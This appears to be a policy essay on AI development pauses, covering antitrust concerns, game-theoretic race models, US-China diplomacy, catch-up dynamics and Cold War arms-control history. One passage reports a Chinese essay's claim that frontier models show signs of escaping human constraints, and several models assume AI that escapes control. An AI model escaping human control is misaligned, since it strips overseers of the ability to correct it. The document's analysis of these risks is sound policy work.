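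The wording of OpenAI's proposal matters for the same reason. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as a measure that labs could use "individually", each committing itself to common limits. A company that limits its own work without consulting anyone faces much less legal risk than one that does so by agreement. But if every lab announced the same limit after talking to the others, a court might conclude that they had agreed. An accord signed at the White House wouldn't remove that risk by itself. In 1940, American oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

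Competitors can also get into legal trouble by exchanging secrets, and auditors may help them avoid this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access like that of the company's internal risk teams. Evaluators of this kind could tell the public whether a lab was within a limit without revealing to its competitors how it trains its models.

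### How well the accusation holds up

A rule can apply to every company and still favour the one that proposed it, so it helps to ask who would have to change their plans. The 2023 letter would have restricted OpenAI much more than it would have restricted Musk. Anthropic's offer doesn't bind it yet, but according to Faisal, the company did delay pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because of concerns about AI improving itself. Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals to do the same, though six weeks is a short delay.

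OpenAI also accepted some disadvantages. It showed competitors where it stood by publishing its perplexity figures, and it says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", although that pause followed a failure in its own security. Its proposal is harder to judge because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. A limit just beyond the best existing model would stop the leader first and could let others catch up on this measure, while a limit far beyond it would stop nobody for some time. Downes read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there were no limits. Larsen and colleagues were more hopeful, because labs could amend an imperfect standard once they had one.

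Most of the proposals exempt small developers. Altman's licences, SB 53 and the scheme by Alaga and Schuett all focus on the most capable models or the largest companies, and a cap on perplexity would not affect a developer whose models were well short of it. This rebuts the simplest version of the accusation, that compliance costs would ruin start-ups everywhere. But a start-up would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor to the leaders, and the exemption doesn't help a company that wants to give away a frontier model. Both restrictions may be justified, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it, but they protect the companies already at the frontier from some competition.

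Many people who would gain nothing from Anthropic's or OpenAI's success support some kind of pause. Alaga and Schuett cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of large corporations, called in 2026 for Trump and Xi to agree on an international pause. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that would stop the leading developers from building better models for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to protect them. Support from the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence, because AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares.

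Mittal can fairly reply that sincere supporters may still produce a bad rule. On Mittal's account, Sanders would strengthen the oligopolies he opposes. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers gained because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in June 2023, casting worried researchers as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had a commercial interest in the argument too.

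A product can be harmful even if some of the companies that support restricting it stand to profit. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had reason to hope that it could sell the substitutes when it came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986, but the chemicals were still damaging the ozone layer.

Self-interest does make a company's warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that frontier AI is gravely dangerous. If a company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't, hearing the warning should raise that estimate only to about 27 per cent. If an independent scientist would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real but only 10 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the same warning should raise it to about 69 per cent. Even the company's warning raises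 the estimate a little, so it should not be taken as evidence of safety. A government persuaded by the independent scientists could still reject the company's draft of the rules.

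## Does the side that cheats really gain?

The incentive to break a restraint agreement depends partly on how dangerous frontier AI is. A country or company that secretly carries on and builds something it can't control may suffer the disaster along with everyone else. Opponents of such agreements usually assume that the cheater will come out ahead.

### When the winner shares the disaster

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three races between two players. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 point by building a weapon, and a player who alone has one takes the other's possessions, worth 10 points. In a "suicide race", both players lose 10 points if anyone builds. In the third race, if either player builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of that disaster, and if they survive, the rules of the ordinary arms race apply. One player's expected score in each race is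 as follows.

| | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arms race** | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| **Suicide race** | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| **50% chance of disaster** | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Whatever the other player does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse choice in the suicide race. In the third race, each player does best by copying the other, which makes it an assurance game. By the same arithmetic, it remains an assurance game for any chance of disaster between 45 and 90 per cent.

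Grace made up the numbers and claims only that AI developers may not be in an arms race. If everybody understood that a certain kind of AI would almost surely kill its makers, developers would hold back without a treaty. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people rarely do because almost nobody wants to.

Grace also describes a much less dangerous case, where unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Even so, the player does best to put everything into safety, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, who will probably win. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research, and Grace's friends doubted that it would.

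### How likely a disaster has to be

In Gan's main example, a country that advances alone runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a secret breakout is worth more to it than mutual restraint. Gan doesn't calculate how high that risk would have to be before cheating stopped paying, but the answer follows from the paper's formula. If the risk is *p*, a breakout is worth

(1 − *p*) × 5 − 0.8,

and mutual restraint is worth 2.5. The two are equal when *p* is 0.34. Above that, a country that is sure its rival will pause does better to pause as well. At *p* = 0.36, with Gan's other values unchanged, the payoffs are:

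| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.44, 2.4 |
| **Leader advances** | 2.4, 0.44 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A country that expects its rival to race still gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.44 by pausing. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, but a country must be about 85 per cent sure that its rival will pause before it does so itself, because it gains only 0.1 by pausing if the rival also pauses and loses 0.56 if the rival races.

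The threshold also depends on how much a country values strategic control. Gan assumes control is worth four times as much as survival. If it were worth only as much as survival, a country wouldn't gain by cheating even if racing alone carried only the 10 per cent risk that remains when both countries pause. If control were worth more than six times as much, the country would gain by cheating even if racing alone carried the 40 per cent risk that Gan assigns to a race between two.

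Most researchers put the danger well below 34 per cent. Roussel and colleagues cite a median forecast of around 5 per cent for human extinction from AI, and surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe on a similar scale. Those figures are for AI in general, and a country that hurried in secret might run a higher risk. Still, someone who accepted these estimates and shared Gan's values would expect to gain by cheating. Grace's argument holds only for people who are more pessimistic than that or less eager to dominate.

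The leader may also need less fear of catastrophe than the follower to agree to a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of losing control if it wins. Suppose the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states will each match the other's pause only if they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one state is far enough ahead to win 80 per cent of the time when both pause, that threshold falls to 0.04 for the leader but rises to 3.1 for the follower. The leader can expect to win without taking the risk, while the follower would give up its best chance of overtaking.

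### Why danger might not stop a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared danger doesn't deter anyone once a race is under way. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system that might ruin the world. A country faces that ruin whether it waits or deploys first, so only the prize for winning affects its choice. In this model, greater danger widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Smaller disasters wouldn't serve as a warning, because the winner would still take the prize.

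The reasoning is sound if somebody is certain to deploy. But if the rival would stop, a country that holds back avoids the ruin, so the harm no longer cancels out of the comparison. Tan contrasts the paper with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Both results appear in Grace's third race, where building is the better choice if the other player builds and the worse one if the other player abstains.

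The heads of two leading labs have said they are willing to stop if others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from Davos that January, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world.

But a firm may gain a lot before the danger becomes great enough to stop it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Even if they can see each other perfectly, they keep going roughly as long as further development raises a firm's profits at a faster rate than it brings on disaster. If another year's work would raise profits by 30 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of disaster in that year wouldn't stop them. An agreement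 that stopped work sooner would still leave each firm wanting to cheat, despite the risk to both.

### What rivals learn about each other

In other models, pausing is not an option, and competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

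More information usually makes this race more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bitter rivals, wide range of capability (*e* = 1, μ = 2)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Milder rivals, narrow range (*e* = 0.5, μ = 1)** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's strength has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so it is reluctant to spoil a victory by taking risks. When teams know only their own strength, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When teams know each other's strength, they take risks whenever they are close in strength. Among bitter rivals whose strength varies widely, two teams are more likely to be close than both to be weak, so knowing each other's strength is the most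 dangerous case. When the rivals are less hostile, a smaller lead is enough to make the leader careful, and knowing each other's strength can be safer than knowing only their own.

In this model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If a small lead makes victory only slightly more likely, a state gains little by cutting corners, and both states take more care. The race is then safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when they keep them private, because states that find they are far apart compete less. In the paper's main example, where capabilities run up to 1.44, making them public is more dangerous only if luck matters so little that a lead of 0.1 wins more than about 65 per cent of the time.

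Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000, most of them built after it knew it was ahead, so ignorance explains the start of the build-up better than its size.

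Under a restraint agreement, a country has a reason to stop if inspectors find evidence that its rival has stopped. But evidence that the rival is only a few months behind could make both countries more reckless if the agreement later broke down.

### How people play the game

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, reviews experiments in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. People cooperate more when the game is likely to continue, but many still defect when lasting cooperation is possible in theory. Cooperation becomes common only when it is also a reasonable choice for a player unsure of the other's intentions.

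In the two-lab game with scores from 4 for a breakout down to 1 for being left behind, restraint can last if each player values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if a player thinks the other is equally likely to race from the start or to hold back until somebody cheats, holding back is the better choice only if they value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one.

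These experiments support the idea that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other's goodwill, but they are weaker evidence about governments. The players are mostly students who risk small sums, know the payoffs exactly and can practise on one partner after another. A government may face only one race to superintelligence, doesn't know the payoffs, and can't start again with a new rival if it loses.

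Researchers have also begun to test games designed to resemble an AI race. In one by Domingos and Han, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, a company moves forward by 1 each round if it develops safely, at a cost, or by 1.5 if it doesn't. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. Only the winner then faces a risk, which depends on its own unsafe choices, so the game doesn't test whether people hold back to avoid a disaster that would affect everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads players to develop less safely, which fits the models in which a follower has more reason than a leader to take risks.

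### What Washington and Beijing say about the danger

President Trump's public statements shifted during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

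These remarks fit a president who thinks AI is risky but manageable, and who worries at least as much about losing to China. In Gan's game, those beliefs make cheating attractive.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published that month by Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, expressed far more alarm. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

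The essay shows that the Party is willing to publish such fears, but not that its leaders would give up a lead because of them. A government that is behind has reason to stress the danger if that might slow its rival, and a government that is ahead has reason to play it down. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what either government believes.

The two governments have also discussed the subject directly. Trump said in June that he had raised cooperation on AI safety in Beijing. In September their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns while preparing for a summit later that week, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). In the Chinese account of the summit, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), President Xi told Trump that they could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. ABC News' *China and the US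 agree* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The White House added that they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a channel through which each government could quickly warn the other if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel is based on the same premise as Grace's argument, that an escaped model is a danger to both countries, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation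 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed that the two governments were still far apart on common rules.

### When only one side is afraid

Suppose Beijing puts a lone racer's risk of catastrophe at 36 per cent and Washington at 20 per cent, and both otherwise share Gan's values. Beijing would keep an agreement with a partner it trusted. But Washington values a breakout at 3.2 and mutual restraint at 2.5, so it would cheat without inspection. If Beijing knows this, it will race too, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.44. One government's lower estimate of the risk is therefore enough to restart the race, whichever government holds it.

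Beijing needs to be 85 per cent confident of American restraint to hold back, so even a one-in-five chance that Washington privately thinks the danger is small would be enough to make it race. A president who calls the danger a hoax in September and accepts guardrails in November makes that confidence harder to reach.

Fudenberg and Koh find something similar when each firm suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race until disaster. An endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely only when trust is high. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states consider losing control equally bad, and leave the effect of unequal beliefs for later work.

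Governments could bring their estimates closer by sharing evidence. A credible Chinese report of a model escaping control might persuade American officials more than an essay in Qiushi would, and Beijing could send it through the new channel. Tan would expect little from this as long as the winner still took everything, but in Gan's game even a partial change of mind makes an agreement easier to enforce. At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, a breakout is worth only 2.7, and inspectors need only a 12 per cent chance of exposing a cheat in time, rather than 32 per cent.

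## Does a pause preserve a lead, and whom do its terms favour?

American critics expect a slowdown to give away their country's lead, while Chinese critics expect it to make that lead permanent. Which view is closer to the truth depends partly on how the trailing country makes progress and partly on what the terms still allow each side to do.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan models a follower that advances by doing its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds the same amount of capability every month. Learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

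Let *a* be the monthly gain from the follower's own research, *c* the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning, and G₀ the gap when the leader halts. From then on, a gap of G shrinks at a rate of *a* + *c*G per month. After *t* months it is

G(*t*) = (G₀ + *a*/*c*)e^(−*ct*) − *a*/*c*.

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

T = (1/*c*) × ln(1 + *c*G₀/*a*).

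Suppose the gap is 60 points and both countries have been advancing by 10 points a month, so the leader is six months ahead. The follower gets 8 of its 10 points from learning and 2 from its own research. Then *c* is 8/60, and T is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months. The follower closes 41 points in the first six months but needs another six months to close the last 19. If it had produced all 10 points itself, it would have caught up in six months. A leader can therefore stop alone for longest when its follower mostly copies.

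Both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from observing real followers. Gan worked backwards from these figures to find how much the follower must be learning from the leader. In the full model, where compute grows and better AI speeds up research, the follower owes 81 per cent of its initial progress to the leader. Nobody has measured this share for China. Scher and colleagues thought that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after the United States stopped, half the time in the scenario.

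A leader that only slows down may never lose its lead. If it keeps advancing by *v* points a month, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*c*. The gap never closes if *v* is at least as large as *a*. If *v* is smaller, the follower overtakes unless the leader finishes the race first. In the example, the leader has to make 2 points a month to stay ahead, a fifth of its full speed. At 1 point a month, the follower passes it after about 16 months. At 5 points a month, the gap settles at 22.5 points, but if the leader later had to halt, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of 12.

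In the full model, the leader can stay ahead by using only 0.9 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. This result follows from the same two assumed figures, which imply a weak follower. If the two had equally capable AI, the follower's own research would run at 13 per cent of the leader's pace.

Keeping the lead also doesn't guarantee safety. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a ceiling. If the follower posed no danger, the rule would cut the risk over the whole race from 75 to 65 per cent. When the follower races too, the rule raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The leader slows most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up even though it has built up safety knowledge only half as fast.

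### When both countries pause

If both countries keep to a pause, the gap between their models stays the same, as followers fear. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and needs less time to reach the level at which the leader paused.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause to each country after paying for inspection (a race is worth 1.0) |
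|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.70 |

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating sooner, and the cost of doing so uses up what the countries gain from the pause. After month 18.9, neither country will pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when the planned 36-month pause would be so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheat caught up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. Cooperation would also fail earlier, at month 10.9, if the leader needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm.

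A pause can thus preserve the visible lead while reducing the protection it gives. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling during the pause if the follower's compute stopped growing, so the leader has a reason to demand a freeze on data centres as well as on training. But a follower with fewer chips would then be stuck with its shortage, so the term that would most reassure the leader would also give the follower the most reason to fear lock-in.

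These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because they depend on the assumed lead, catch-up time and growth of compute, and on the made-up payoffs and monitoring costs in Gan's game. The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that period also shrank as compute grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4, because the follower would no longer be safe from the leader.

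The model also assumes that a leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. Yet in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and escapes detection for all 36 months still loses the race. The leader restarts on schedule and is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Cheating would help the follower only if it could use its temporary lead before then. This result considerably weakens the leader's case against a pause, provided the follower's research is as slow as Gan assumes.

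### When the rivals are closer

Rivals that are more alike have less time to answer each other's cheating. The follower in the main example slows down as it runs out of things to learn, but a follower that relies on its own research doesn't, and its research speeds up as it gets more chips.

Gan keeps the six-month lead and changes only where the follower's progress comes from. If learning supplies 41 per cent of that progress instead of 81, the follower needs 7.6 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and cooperation fails at month 2.5. If it relies entirely on its own research, it needs six months, and at the baseline price of monitoring the pause can't begin. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because it has more chips now than the leader had at the same stage.

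When two countries have equally capable AI, neither has a lead to protect it, and whichever cheats moves ahead at once. A pause can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a country that cheats needs the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress to win, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough. A leader that expects its rival to catch up therefore has a reason to negotiate early, while its lead still gives it time to respond to cheating.

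Unequal terms also shorten a pause. In the main example, each country expects half of the strategic control if neither breaks out. If the follower expects only 45 per cent, whether the countries pause or race, it has less to lose by cheating, and cooperation fails at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. If the leader agreed to equal shares during the pause, even though it would still win 55 per cent in a race, cooperation would last until about month 18 by Gan's formulas. The concession would lower the pause's value to the leader from 2.68 to 2.5 before monitoring costs, still far more than the 1.12 it would expect from racing.

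### Two offers to ban multiple warheads

Gan's countries stop all work on more capable AI, but negotiators usually limit only some activities, and each side has a reason to protect the activity it needs most. The United States and the Soviet Union both did this when they discussed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets.

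*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the talks through American records. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968, partly so that its missiles could overwhelm Soviet defences. But MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting, because a few missiles could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos. By June 1969 the United States had flight-tested land-based missiles with MIRVs seven times and planned 21 more tests within a year. The Soviet Union did not begin testing its own until 1973.

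Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their numbers of missile launchers and ban MIRVs and missile defences. Timing was important because satellites or radar could probably detect flight tests, but no satellite could count the warheads inside a missile once it was in its silo. President Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan, and privately called MIRVs the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Time magazine had expected the Soviet Union to be the side that stalled, predicting that it would almost surely delay serious talks until it had caught up.

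In April 1970 the two countries finally exchanged proposals on MIRVs.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Flight tests** | Banned | Allowed |
| **Production** | Allowed | Banned |
| **Deployment** | Banned | Banned |
| **Inspectors on site** | Required | None |
| **Where it would have left the United States** | With a tested design and the right to stockpile it | With a tested design it could not build |
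| **Where it would have left the Soviet Union** | Without a tested design, and with no way to get one | Free to test until it caught up |

If the American ban had collapsed, the United States could have put its stockpile on missiles at once, while the Soviet Union would have had to begin testing. If the Soviet ban had collapsed, the two countries might have started from the same point.

The American choice had an innocent reason, since tests were the easiest stage to detect from outside and production was among the hardest. But that doesn't explain the demand for inspectors. The State Department, Smith's agency, the scientific advisers to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy all believed that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Kieninger concludes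 that Nixon and Kissinger added inspectors because they knew the Soviet Union would refuse. On this reading, the offer would satisfy Congress, which wanted a ban, with no risk of bringing one about. McCloy complained to Nixon that the offer left the government open to the charge of making an unreasonable proposal.

Not everyone in Washington wanted an advantage. A month earlier, Spiers had told a senior State Department colleague in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (1970) that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would best serve American security.

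Soviet motives are harder to establish. According to *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov argued for a production ban and said that only people "interested in a further race" could defend multiple warheads. But American officials also had good reason to be suspicious, because the Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union finish the tests it still needed and gave the Americans no way to check for secret production.

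Banning all three stages would have removed the most obvious advantage from each offer. Such a ban became harder after the summer of 1970, when the United States completed its MIRV tests. A test ban alone would then have stopped only the Soviet Union, and Kieninger thinks that Moscow could have accepted only a complete ban. Potter (1977) called it a myth that the time for a verifiable ban had passed, but neither government gave up the weapon.

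### What SALT I left free

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 allowed the United States 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,607. The limits at sea were 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Defense's official history, the agreement did not limit MIRVs, the number of warheads or the modernisation of existing weapons.

Many American critics saw the lower American limits as a surrender. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, responded in a letter to Ronald Reagan by comparing warheads instead. By his figures, the United States would have about 5,900 and the Soviet Union 3,700. Which country the agreement favoured therefore depended on whether one compared the limits or the number of warheads.

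Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate it would still have had fewer warheads than the total Haig gave for the United States when the agreement expired, so Kissinger's prediction may have been right. But the lead was worth less than he had expected. The Soviet Union had larger missiles, which could eventually carry more warheads, and MIRVs on both sides made it more dangerous to wait in a crisis. In March 1973 Kissinger said privately that even equal numbers would make it "a first strike world again".

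Smith had warned of this in 1969, saying that by limiting some weapons and not others "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency had predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, which would mean 3,200 warheads if it had 400 of them.

In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, while the United States would have kept those it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused. Three months later, Kissinger privately described the American position on MIRVs as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline that each country could have 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs. An equal limit had become acceptable once both countries had the weapon. But the limit was so high that it allowed thousands of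 warheads, and Ford never turned it into a treaty.

### How often the proposer wanted an edge

American officials sought an advantage even in agreements they also hoped would make war less likely. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, quotes a memo in which Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted 12 sites. When it seemed that Congress would pay for only two, they supported a low limit for both countries, so that the Soviet Union could build no more than Congress allowed the United States. When senators then appeared willing to fund more, the Pentagon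 demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviet Union insisted on equal numbers, and the treaty allowed two each.

Laird and Packard still got some of what they wanted. The treaty permitted limited testing, did not restrict research short of testing, and let either country withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Laird and Packard hoped to hold back Soviet defences until the United States was ready to build its own. Trachtenberg thinks the Soviet Union signed to hold back the Americans. Both governments could expect to gain because they had different expectations of what would happen later. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

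Two rivals can also sign because they want different things. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home.

The historian James Cameron, whose 2018 work Coe and Vaynman discuss, argues that beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing the United States was to pursue arms control. Nixon's remarks support this. He recalled that America had outnumbered the Soviet Union ten to one during the Cuban missile crisis, regretted that this was no longer true, and told his military chiefs in 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

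Suspicion of the proposer was justified in most of these cases. The freeze that the United States proposed in 1964 would have preserved its lead, as NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* points out. Each MIRV offer of 1970 favoured the country that made it, and so did Kissinger's request in 1973. But most of this evidence comes from American records, and a few famous disputes can't show how often governments make such offers. A selfish motive also doesn't always produce unequal terms. The Pentagon wanted the United States to have four times as many defence sites as the Soviet Union, but had to accept the same number.

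### Why wanting an advantage need not prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that seeks superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. If it expects to win an arms race, it can ask for a treaty that gives it the same advantage without the expense.

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union are competing for something worth 100, and each would lose 5 by racing for it. If both expect the race to give the United States 60 and the Soviet Union 40, they expect to be left with 55 and 35. A treaty that divided the prize 60 to 40 would leave both better off, and the United States would not have to give up its superiority.

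The reply works less well when the two countries disagree about who would win. Suppose the United States expects to get 65 from the race, the Soviet Union expects 50, and each would spend 5 on it. They then expect to be left with 60 and 45. Those add up to 105, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Something like this seems to have happened with MIRVs. Nixon and Kissinger expected technology to restore the American advantage and underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. Soviet leaders had put off talks in 1967 until they reached parity.

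Coe and Vaynman's explanation for failed agreements is that inspection reveals too many secrets, but this only partly fits the case. Inspectors might have been necessary to check missiles in their silos, but much of the American government thought it could detect flight tests without them. Nixon wanted to keep testing, and better ways of protecting secrets would not have changed his mind.

American and Chinese leaders may disagree about the AI race in the same way. Many Americans expect chip controls to keep China behind, while Kyle Chan thinks they may eventually strengthen Chinese chipmaking. If each government expects its own position to improve with time, neither will accept terms based on the other's forecast.

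They would also have to settle what a pause would still allow, as would the companies now arguing over OpenAI's yardstick. A ban on training but not on new data centres would favour the United States, while a cap at the level of today's best models would favour China.

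## Can cheating be found in time?

Each country would have to check that the others kept to the limits of a pause, whatever work it allowed. A government first has to notice a possible breach, then prove it to its allies and often to doubters at home, and respond before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. Years can pass between these steps. The United States suspected a secret Soviet biological weapons programme for a decade before it had a witness, and even then the Soviet government denied the programme existed.

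### Bombs and earthquakes

Scientists from the American and Soviet alliances met in Geneva in July 1958 to design a system for policing a permanent ban on nuclear tests, a few months before the two superpowers halted testing for almost three years. Explosions in the air or the oceans seemed detectable, because they send out sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up far away. But a deep underground explosion traps its debris in the rock, so only its seismic waves escape, and earthquakes also produce seismic waves.

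Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the experts relied on a single clue to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas after an earthquake it should first move down at some stations.

The size of the network depended on how small a bomb it had to identify. The Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. They settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained tremors a year for inspectors to investigate.

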